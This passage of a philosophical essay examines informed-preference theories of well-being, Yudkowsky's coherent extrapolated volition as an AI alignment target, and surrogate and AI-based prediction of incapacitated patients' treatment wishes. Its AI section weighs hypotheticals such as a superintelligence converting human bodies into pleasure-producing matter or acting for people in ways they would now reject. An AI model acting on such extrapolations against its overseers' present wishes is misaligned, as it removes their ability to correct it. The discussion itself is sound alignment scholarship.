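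Shemmer points out that requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, which is what the theory is supposed to define. He proposes instead that the adviser may recommend only what he could, at least in principle, justify to someone whom A has good reason to trust. Suppose that A's informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He may then want A to convert too, even though it could be unreasonable for A to do so. Shemmer's constraint rules out such advice. He thinks this is the only coherent reading of Railton's theory, but argues that the resulting notion no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by a person's well-being.

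### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what entitles these philosophers to improve people's wants. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and nobody would need to change the battery. Enoch argues that subjectivists, who hold that things are good for people because people want them, have no obvious reason to correct those wants. If they correct them to get closer to the truth about what is good, they seem to admit that this truth doesn't depend on wants.

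Subjectivists can answer that informed wants give more believable results than actual ones, which in Lonnie's case favour the milk. Enoch replies that many possible theories would give believable results, and that a good theory needs something else in its favour. The philosopher David Lewis appeals instead to the ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when unsure whether it would be good for us. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, in an independent fact that a fuller view helps them to find. He exempts philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel notes that this exemption is a large one, because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their accounts as revisions.

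Sobel also gives a reason for idealising that Enoch hadn't considered. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours and varies the order. These precautions let the person respond to each flavour as it is, without a lingering taste of something else, and the tester can take them without any view about which flavour ought to win. Sobel argues that information similarly gives a person an accurate idea of what an option would be like. If someone wants a thing only because they misunderstand it, they want something they have imagined. There is an independent truth to get right, but it is about what the option is like, not whether it is good.

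Enoch had also argued that subjectivists should start from actual wants, because Railton himself thought that a person's good must engage that very person and not an imaginary adviser. Sobel is unconvinced, because visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat and don't regard the wants they would form on hearing the answer as alien. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

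Lonnie's case can't settle this dispute because he already wants to feel better and is mistaken only about the means. Donald Hubin's view, which relies on what people actually want for its own sake, also favours clear fluids once someone supplies the facts about milk. Idealising a person's desires gives a different answer only when new information changes what they want for its own sake. Railton describes an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out to be a mathematician, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer a career in philosophy. Depending on how the story is told, he has either found a better route to a life he already wanted or come to want a different life.

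Sobel's defence is persuasive for ice cream and many similar choices, but it depends on an accurate forecast. He says that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it can't provide one, and his 1994 paper argued that nobody could provide one for all of a person's possible lives. His reason for idealising is therefore weakest for the largest choices, where people most need to know what would be good for them. He still considers informed desire the most plausible account available.

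Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism does require idealisation, but not the kind most subjectivists have in mind. Elsewhere he has proposed that a person's good is what they would judge to be good for them if their beliefs about it were coherent and complete. This procedure idealises the person's own outlook. For example, a man may believe that only achievement matters for his life and also that his idle summers were among the best things in it. He would have to resolve that conflict to make his beliefs coherent, and more information about his options might not help. This gives Dorsey a reason to idealise that doesn't depend on a perfect forecast. But there may be several ways to make the man's beliefs coherent, and choosing one would then require a further reason.

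### What Lonnie can do with the standard

Even if Lonnie had read Railton's essay and agreed with it, he would still crave milk. To work out what Lonnie-Plus would want for him, he would have to know that he is dehydrated and what milk would do to him, and if he knew that, he wouldn't need Lonnie-Plus.

The definition explains how Lonnie can be wrong about his own good without appealing to anyone else's values. Railton contrasts him with Tad, a traveller in the same condition who wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Whether Tad knows he is dehydrated or is just lucky, he recovers because his wants match his interests. Lonnie's case shows that merely believing they matched would not have cured him.

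Lonnie may learn what is good for him without understanding why. As Railton continues the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then sees a 7-Up sign at a shop, buys a bottle because it looks familiar, and drinks several more before falling asleep. In the morning he feels much better. When he is ill on later trips, he looks for 7-Up or something like it, and he eventually comes to want clear fluids and dislike milk. Railton suggests that people's wants often move towards their interests through such trial and error. He expects people to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders, other things being equal, and to agree most about what is good where they are alike and the matter requires no esoteric knowledge.

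Lonnie learns because the effects appear within a day, he can tell that he feels better, and he falls ill often enough to try again. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't try both lives and compare the results. Her choice will also change what she cares about, so being content afterwards is weak evidence that she chose well. Railton accepts that people can live out a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

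Someone else could apply the standard on Lonnie's behalf, as relatives sometimes try to do for a patient who can't decide. A doctor might tell him that he would want water if he knew what she knows, and a man selling milk could tell him the same about milk. Facts about Lonnie's body and tastes make the doctor right and the milk seller wrong, but Lonnie doesn't know those facts, so until he drinks something he can only decide whom to trust.

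## Coherent extrapolated volition, or what humanity would want if it knew more

Lonnie can't work out what Lonnie-Plus would want for him, but a machine that understood him well enough might. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do this for everyone, by predicting what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and acting on the wishes they would share. He didn't trust any programmer, including himself, to write down a list of what is good.

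In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B. If a friend knows where the diamond is and hands Fred box A anyway, the friend has done what Fred asked without helping him.

Fred, like Lonnie, makes his mistake because he lacks one fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a powerful AI to run. Even now, Fred wouldn't want a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips. But he would need years of education before he could write the code himself, and the code he wrote could depend on chance events in those years. Fred as he is now might not recognise any of the people he could become.

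Someone must therefore specify a procedure that takes a description of Fred's mind, together with facts such as where the diamond is, and returns what he would want. Yudkowsky points out that a procedure meant to do this may not do it. For example, a programmer could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves as his wishes.

### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky's definition begins with "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Fred, who wants a diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A, would choose box B if he knew more. Thinking faster includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would be enough.

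The definition also asks what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This goes further than Railton's account, in which the adviser knows more than the actual person but need not be any kinder.

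People also form their values by dealing with one another, so the AI should predict how they would have "grown up farther together" rather than what each would conclude alone. Finally, it should count only the desires that people would want it to count, and it may rewrite its own procedure if they would want that.

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky considered having it act on each person's wishes separately, but rejected this as a starting point because the programmers would have to settle permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. A collective procedure could still hand control to individuals later.

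Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, illustrates the purpose of extrapolation with ancient Greeks who have to program a superintelligence. If they told it to pursue what they valued, it might arrange glorious deaths in battle. They would do better to ask it what they would value after learning more and considering more arguments.

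### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean unpredictability in what a person would want. For example, someone's volition has spread if there is a 30% chance they will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the actual person. Fred would agree to box B at once, so the distance is short. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

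Coherence is strong agreement among wishes that are neither muddled nor spread. It differs from a majority vote because a weak, muddled preference in 60% of humanity may lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He demoted these weighting rules before he finished the essay, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the procedure with a better one.

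Where spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave options open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. In a later remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that those wishes will agree.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the proposal traces all of humanity's moral disagreements to misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that our best selves would reject. Yudkowsky expected reflection to bring people closer together. He argued that the wishes of groups who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But he accepted that humanity may want nothing coherent, and said that programmers must not force an answer. The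 objection therefore counts against his optimism more than his definition, since the AI will have very little to do if the objection is correct.

Yudkowsky did not recommend long-distance extrapolation to human helpers. He wrote that people predict one another badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision. An AI that extrapolated further could do things for Fred's sake that he would now reject.

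### A majority that would vote for cruelty

Yudkowsky worried that most people might be selfish even after extrapolation. If 80% were, they might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing. He called this a real possibility.

One reader wanted the programmers to rule out such outcomes in advance. Yudkowsky refused because the programmers would be imposing their moral views on everyone. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He was willing to consider an off switch, controlled by a "Last Judge" chosen for tolerance, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But even a good future could shock this judge, as the America of 2000 would have shocked most Americans of 1800, including many who opposed slavery.

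The later Arbital entry says that nobody should give this goal to their first advanced AI, because the mission would be open-ended and even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. A first AI should do some limited task instead. If no definition of extrapolation yields any agreement, the programmers have probably chosen badly and should rethink, but they shouldn't try a dozen definitions, because the first to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

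The entry suggests a check against the selfish majority. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to the project and use them to make a single yes-or-no decision on the result for everyone. If the decision was no, the AI would extrapolate again, leaving out whatever parts of people's decision-making would ignore others if given unchecked power. If the new result also failed the check, the AI would shut down.

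The method of combining wishes can also go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a parliament in which representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen one decides. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to the other 99%, and each of them would choose it for everyone, then a breakdown in bargaining is worth

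0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to them. They would do better to accept a deal worth 0, so the 1% could demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal. Extrapolating people's wishes more accurately wouldn't help, because the trouble lies in the bargaining rule.

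Someone also has to decide whose volition to extrapolate. The entry proposes everyone now alive, partly because this is a simple line that most people might accept. A commenter replied that others could argue just as well for everyone who has ever lived, for future generations, or for weighting people by their present influence. Under the entry's rule, if the city were deciding whether to close its port, the residents of 2076 would count only as much as today's extrapolated residents wanted them to.

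*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) adds the kind of restriction that Yudkowsky refused to add. It keeps an idealised target, but requires the AI to be accurate, honest, competent and lawful even if idealised people would want otherwise. If they endorsed deceiving people for their own good, Yudkowsky's AI would do it, but an AI that met these requirements would not. The paper argues that almost any set of goals needs these four things to succeed. This is convincing for accuracy and competence, which extrapolation itself requires. The paper concedes that the argument is less certain for honesty and lawfulness, so a ban on lies that idealised people would want needs some other justification.

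### Telling the AI to do what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classed Yudkowsky's proposal as a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying a process for working out what is good instead of listing good things. He also discussed two alternatives. Under moral rightness, the AI does what is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Under moral permissibility, the AI takes whichever morally permissible action humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would prefer.

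Moral rightness is meant for a world in which some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If torturing artificial minds is wrong in this sense, the AI won't allow it, even if 80% of extrapolated humanity would. But doing what is right could be terrible for people. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, the AI might convert all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

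Moral permissibility is less demanding, because the AI would follow people's wishes within moral limits. But it would not save humanity if the best action were the only permissible one. Bostrom was inclined to keep one galaxy for people and devote a hundred billion others to producing pleasure, even if keeping that one were morally forbidden. Anyone who shares that inclination doesn't want the AI to put morality first in every case.

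Coherent extrapolated volition does not depend on whether there are moral facts, because it refers only to what people would want. If there are none, an AI told to do what is morally right would have nothing to find, so Bostrom has it fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut down. His moral permissibility instruction also tells the AI to shut down if there are no moral facts, although one could argue that everything would then be permissible, which would make the instruction equivalent to coherent extrapolated volition.

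If there are moral facts, an AI that follows people's wishes may miss them. Yudkowsky replied that extrapolation would find any moral argument that would persuade every open-minded person, though he thought such an argument unlikely to exist.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a view in which moral facts exist but depend on how people judge. A child who counts six apples and gets five has made a mistake, because her own way of counting, done properly, gives six. Similarly, a person can be wrong about what their own way of making moral judgements would conclude with more knowledge and more arguments. A pill that made someone want to murder children wouldn't make murder right, because "right" refers to what that person's way of judging before taking the pill would conclude.

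This theory concerns what each person means by "right", not humanity's joint volition. Yudkowsky said in 2004 that the joint volition would have no moral authority and that he wouldn't have to agree with it. He saw it mainly as a fair way to choose a goal for the AI. The comparison with counting also assumes that each person's mind already contains one definite way of reflecting. There may be many ways to improve a person's judgement, with different results, whereas there is only one correct way to count apples.

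### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some process of idealisation. He had regarded this view as roughly his best guess about the nature of value.

He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in one line of its code. Engineers could give this robot more knowledge and intelligence without changing that line, but they wouldn't need to do so to learn what it values, because they could just read the line. People have no such line, so idealisation has to turn their jumbled desires, habits and beliefs into something consistent. On this view, their values are whatever that process produces, which means nobody can test it by checking whether it preserved their values.

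No human brain could hold all the relevant information, so Carlsmith imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something Carlsmith has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says warily that it is a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz, but thinks it probably isn't conscious. He tells Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be an enormous mistake.

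Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the enhancement, but not whether it would show him something precious or turn him into an alien who happens to share his past. Yudkowsky's measure of distance doesn't settle this. It makes the AI slow to follow galaxy Joe's incomprehensible instructions but quick to heed his warnings, and he has warned against the puppies, so the AI might create neither world.

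A more ordinary case has the same structure. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him would call the effect brainwashing, though after reading the novel he would call it insight. If there are independent facts about value, one of these descriptions may be right. On the view Carlsmith is examining, which one is right depends on whether the altruist's idealisation includes reading the novel.

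### Choosing the procedure

Carlsmith first asks whether the facts alone could determine the right procedure. Full information corrects mistakes about means, such as Lonnie's. But two fully informed Joes might value different things because they read the same books in a different order. Each procedure might therefore produce an adviser with settled wants who disagrees with the others, which adds to the earlier objections to a single informed adviser. Full information also doesn't settle how Joe should resolve a conflict between a simple principle and a strong intuition. A designer could require Joe's idealised self to be calm or empathetic, but that would be a value judgement.

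Joe could instead use the procedure he now trusts most, but he may be undecided about procedures too. Telling him to settle the question by the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote by the best rule. It is also unclear why his attitudes to procedures should overrule his other attitudes. A person may want a colleague to suffer and also want to be rid of that desire, and the theory needs a reason for favoring the second desire over the first. Some people would also choose bad procedures, such as one that locked in their present beliefs before they learned anything.

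The remaining option is to use whatever procedure Joe would choose after being idealised. This is circular unless someone first says how to idealise him. Requiring that the person a procedure produces approve of it rules out few procedures, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith also considers idealising Joe only partway, for example by letting ten copies of him think for a thousand years while other copies check each step. But he sees no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years.

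Yudkowsky had noticed part of this problem in 2004. He wrote that we can't define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser, but we can ask how we would define it if we knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting person the same question. This avoids the circular definition but assumes that the first changes are improvements. He accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different stable results, and didn't mind as long as the world they produced was a nice place to live. But someone must already be able to tell which worlds are nice to apply that condition.

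*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions the assumption that people's idealised wishes reflect their values more accurately than the preferences they express now, much as Loeb questioned the authority of an informed self. That criticism applies even if every extrapolation procedure gives the same answer.

Carlsmith allows that many procedures might agree, or that some vagueness might be harmless, just as we can call a man bald without knowing exactly how few hairs he must have. Few of Joe's plausible idealised selves, if any, would want to spend all their resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if they disagreed about much else. This reply works for the clearest judgements about what is good for a person, but not for the mirrors and the puppies if his idealised selves are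 divided about them.

### Choosing what to value

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose their values rather than only discover them. Suppose Joe has full information and asks what he should do. The theory tells him to do whatever he would do with full information, but he already has it, so he still has to decide. Carlsmith thinks such choices arise throughout reflection, not just at the end. Joe can treat his idealised selves as advisers, but he decides how much authority they have. A friend of Carlsmith's was troubled that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the process that created it.

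Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply to the objection that a choice answerable to no standard is arbitrary, though he points out that such choices don't feel like picking between two identical things. If he is right, there is a limit to what an agent can do for a less capable principal. An AI could predict what each version of Joe would say, but if Joe hasn't yet decided which of them to trust, the AI couldn't discover his decision, however intelligent it was. Yudkowsky allowed for this by telling the AI to leave options open where humanity hasn't yet decided.

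Two recent papers don't look for a single final answer. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as a forerunner, but doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. It aims instead to support many people's varied goals throughout the development and use of AI. Those goals will sometimes conflict, and someone will then have to decide which to support. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values don't define a unique and unchanging target. It separates the problem of choosing a target from the problems of finding out what people want and handling changes in the target. It recommends judging an AI against a stated target. People can in principle test whether the AI meets that target, but such a test can't show that the target is the right one.

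In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI, asked whether idealisation could serve as an interim view until people work out what morality really is. He compared it with the theory that mathematical truth is whatever an idealised version of us would believe. That theory is unattractive now that better ones exist, but it might have been useful when people were more confused about mathematics.

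Carlsmith replied that he used to think something similar. His reasoning was that if there are independent facts about value and reflection leads to them, a person who follows their idealised self will get those facts right. If reflection doesn't lead to them, the person had no better method anyway. If there are no such facts, the idealising view may be true. He had since become less confident, because this argument assumes that "do your idealization procedure" refers to something definite.

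Dai's suggestion is still better in one respect. If idealisation is a provisional test of what is good rather than its definition, then two procedures that disagree about the same question can't both be right, and people have a reason to keep looking for the error. The suggestion works best for improvements that almost nobody disputes, such as getting sleep or checking the facts, and some philosophers hope to build on these in small steps. The suggestion gives Joe a reason to put off an irreversible choice between the mirrors and the puppies, but it doesn't tell him which to create if he has to choose today.

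## Patients who cannot decide and the people who decide for them

Hospitals often have to treat a patient immediately without knowing what the patient wants. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important decision about their treatment comes up. Some are unconscious, and others have dementia or delirium. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then decides for them. The patient is still the principal, and the surrogate oversees the doctors on the patient's behalf. Courts and legislatures have had to tell surrogates what their decisions should aim for.

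Funer and Hempeler set out a widely accepted order of standards. Suppose a retired teacher is in a coma after a stroke and needs a ventilator. If she wrote an advance directive while she was well, saying which treatments she would refuse, her son should follow it. Many people never write one, and many directives are too vague to fit the case. If she left no usable instructions, her son should choose what she would have chosen, based on her values, past decisions and statements. Lawyers call this substituted judgment. If nobody knows anything about her values, he should act in her best interests by choosing what would benefit her most, judged by what a reasonable person in her position would prefer.

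Substituted judgment is close to the informed preference standard, since both depend on what someone would want if they were in a better condition than they are. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question about what the patient would decide if she were able to, and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to make the same decision. The factual question is hard to answer for a patient who was once able to make such decisions, and much harder for one who never was.

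### Joseph Saikewicz

Joseph Saikewicz was 67 and had lived in Massachusetts state institutions for more than fifty years when doctors found in 1976 that he had leukaemia. He had a profound intellectual disability, with a mental age of under three, and communicated by gestures and grunts. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 50% chance of remission, typically lasting two to thirteen months. It would also make him ill, and staff would probably have to restrain him without being able to explain why. Without chemotherapy he would die within weeks or months, probably without much pain. His court-appointed guardian recommended against treatment, and a judge agreed. The state's highest court upheld the decision that July and gave its reasons in 1977, after Saikewicz had died.

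In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, the court held that Saikewicz had the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else, and that others should exercise it by making the decision he would make if he were competent. That decision had to take his present and future incompetence into account. Most competent people with his disease chose chemotherapy, but the court did not treat this as decisive, because they, unlike him, would understand why they were suffering. Casebriefs' summary for law students reduces the ruling to a broader rule that a person incompetent from birth is not required to receive lifesaving treatment.

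The court imagined something closer to a Saikewicz who becomes competent just long enough to decide than one who had always been competent. The briefly competent man would know that he was about to return to his usual condition, and would foresee strangers holding him down and making him sick for reasons he could no longer understand. Railton's informed adviser similarly considers what to want for himself in the actual person's situation. A Saikewicz who had always been competent would have had a different life, perhaps with a job and opinions about death. He might well have chosen chemotherapy, but we would learn little from his choice about the man in the institution.

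But Lonnie-Plus can start from the fact that Lonnie wants to feel better. The briefly competent Saikewicz has to weigh extra months of life against months of fear, and the actual Saikewicz had never formed a view about anything like that, so whoever imagines him has to supply one. Two judges could agree about every effect of the drugs and still disagree about what he would choose, and no fact about him would show which of them was wrong.

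A judge applying best interests would also have listed the considerations that decided the case, such as the patient's age, the side effects and his inability to cooperate. In the order that Funer and Hempeler describe, best interests would have applied anyway, because he had never been competent. Substituted judgment did lead the court to consider what chemotherapy would be like for him in particular, but it also led the judges to present their own weighing as if it were his choice.

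### Best interests and best interpretation

Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, sets a best-interests standard for decisions about anyone who lacks capacity, including people who once had it. It forbids deciding merely on the basis of someone's age, appearance or condition. The person deciding must consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence the patient if they could decide. The decision-maker must also consult carers and anyone the patient has named, where practicable. According to the Act's official notes, it does not define "best interests" because it covers such a wide range of decisions.

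Someone who has followed these steps and reasonably believes that the decision is in the patient's best interests has complied with section 4. A reasonable belief can be false, so a person can comply and still decide badly. Section 4 is therefore mainly a test, and does little to define the standard being tested. Under it, Saikewicz's doctors would have had to consult the staff who knew him and count his distress as a present feeling. They would still have had to decide how much that distress mattered compared with a few more months of life.

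The United Nations committee that monitors the treaty on disabled people's rights wants to abolish the best-interests standard for adults with disabilities. UN News (2014) reported its view that states must support disabled people in making their own decisions and stop letting others decide for them, for example under guardianship. Under paragraph 21 of the committee's general comment, in the copy held by the Atlas of Torture, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" must replace best interests when nobody can determine what a person wants even after significant efforts. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that the committee has kept its position, urging North Korea to end guardianship and all other substituted decision-making.

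An interpreter would start from what Saikewicz did. If he pulled his arm away from a needle, the interpreter would have to decide whether he was refusing the treatment or only the pain. Small children scream at vaccinations, and few people take this as a judgment about the vaccine. Paul Skowron, of York Law School, warns against assuming that the "best" interpretation means the true one, and notes that the committee has given little guidance on what it does mean. If it means the true one, there could be a best interpretation only if Saikewicz had a will about chemotherapy. If it means something else, the interpreter needs a further standard for choosing between readings of the same gesture.

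### How well relatives predict

Most patients did once have values, so relatives using substituted judgment can at least try to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, to measure how often surrogates succeed. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in situations where they could no longer decide, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. In one scenario, the patient was in a coma for months after a stroke and unable to breathe without a machine, and researchers asked whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next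 of kin.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%). *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes another review, which found that surrogates did better in extreme scenarios and when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment.

These percentages can flatter surrogates. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, researchers asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met any of them could have guessed "yes" every time and been right in 97.5% of cases. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called kappa,

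κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The surrogates also predicted "yes" for 195 patients, though not exactly the same ones. If they had assigned those predictions at random, they would have agreed with the patients in 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of cases. Kappa is therefore about (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18, which is poor. It was no higher in the three other scenarios, although raw agreement over all four averaged 76.5%.

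The 2006 review found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand had not made surrogates' predictions more accurate. Later trials of structured conversations are somewhat more encouraging. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, agreement held steady or rose on all twelve questions after the discussion, but the gains were not statistically significant. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* reports a trial with 426 pairs, in which planning sessions made patients and surrogates more likely to agree on the goals of care.

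A smaller trial in a Swiss hospital, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, enrolled 115 patients. After planning sessions with decision aids, the surrogate or doctor knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases, compared with 30% in the control group. But patients were no more likely to have their wishes fulfilled, except about where they spent their last days. Fewer of those who had the sessions wanted resuscitation or were undecided about it, so the sessions had also changed some of the wishes that surrogates were supposed to learn.

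### The patient's answer as the answer key

In all the prediction studies, researchers count a surrogate as correct when their prediction matches the patient's own answer about an imagined situation. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, explain that researchers use this measure because they cannot find out what patients want while incapacitated. The measure treats the patient's answer as correct, even though the patient may not know much about the treatment they are accepting or refusing.

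*A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions* (Becker, Gross and colleagues, 2025) found that patients' choices about resuscitation can depend on how doctors discuss it with them. Fewer than one in five patients whose heart stops in hospital survive to go home, and about 40% of survivors have substantial neurological damage. Patients often expect much better odds. The trial randomly assigned 206 junior doctors at six Swiss hospitals to one of two kinds of training before they asked newly admitted patients about resuscitation. One group learned to explain the likely outcomes and to use a checklist and a decision aid with pictures and a graph. The other had general communication training. Among 2,663 patients, 50.0% of those who talked to the first group refused resuscitation, compared with 37.2% of the others. The first group's patients also knew more about resuscitation,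 scoring 4.0 out of 6 against 3.2, and felt less uncertain about their choice.

So at least one patient in eight gave a different answer from the one they would have given after the usual conversation. Suppose a daughter predicts that her father would want resuscitation. After the usual conversation he says he does, and her prediction is counted as correct. If he had met a doctor from the first group instead, he might have refused, and the same prediction would have been wrong.

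On an informed preference standard, the better-informed answer should count. The trial supports this to some extent, since the patients who refused more often also knew more. But the decision aid included a picture of a patient on a ventilator, and, as in Velleman's example of the house by the sea, an accurate picture can affect people more than an accurate number. Patients in the first group also reported slightly more pressure, though both groups reported very little (0.7 and 0.4 on a ten-point scale). Becker and colleagues' trial could not separate the effect of the facts from the effect of how doctors presented them.

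Patients' wishes can also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but around 30% changed theirs unpredictably. A surrogate may therefore accurately report a conversation from five years ago and still be wrong about what the patient would want now.

### Predicting patients from data

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, a statistical model might do better. In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tried a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they do not want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule, which used nothing about the patient except the prognosis, was right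 in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates, who knew the patient well, were right in 78.4%. The researchers suspected that surrogates did better here than the 68% in the 2006 review because many of these scenarios were easier than the ones left out.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor, which would also use facts such as age, religion and education. Starke and colleagues used machine learning to train three versions on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). One version used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted whether a person would want resuscitation better than the person's partner did, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6%. As in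 the stroke study, how impressive that is depends on how often guessing the same answer for everyone would have been right.

A more ambitious version would use a language model. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed in 2024 fine-tuning one on a person's own emails, posts and medical records, so that doctors could ask it what the person would want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026. They are encouraged by Starke's results, and by a study in which a model built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. But Starke's predictor learned from survey answers, and the interview study did not concern medical treatment.

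*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested whether language models respond to a patient's wishes once they know them. The study gave four models clinical cases with an added sentence about the patient's values, for example that the patient cared more about quality of life than its length, and checked how aggressive a treatment each model recommended. A model could pass this test and still be unable to work out the values of a patient who had never stated them.

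Nobody can fully validate a predictor for the patients who need it. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who dies cannot confirm the prediction, and one who recovers may answer differently because the illness changed them. They recommend testing predictors on competent people's answers to imagined cases and, where possible, on patients who are about to lose capacity. These tests would show fairly whether a predictor beats a relative. But they would count a prediction as correct if it matched the patient's answer, even if that answer was uninformed, so a model could score well by reproducing patients' mistaken hopes about resuscitation.

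### Why a correct prediction is not consent

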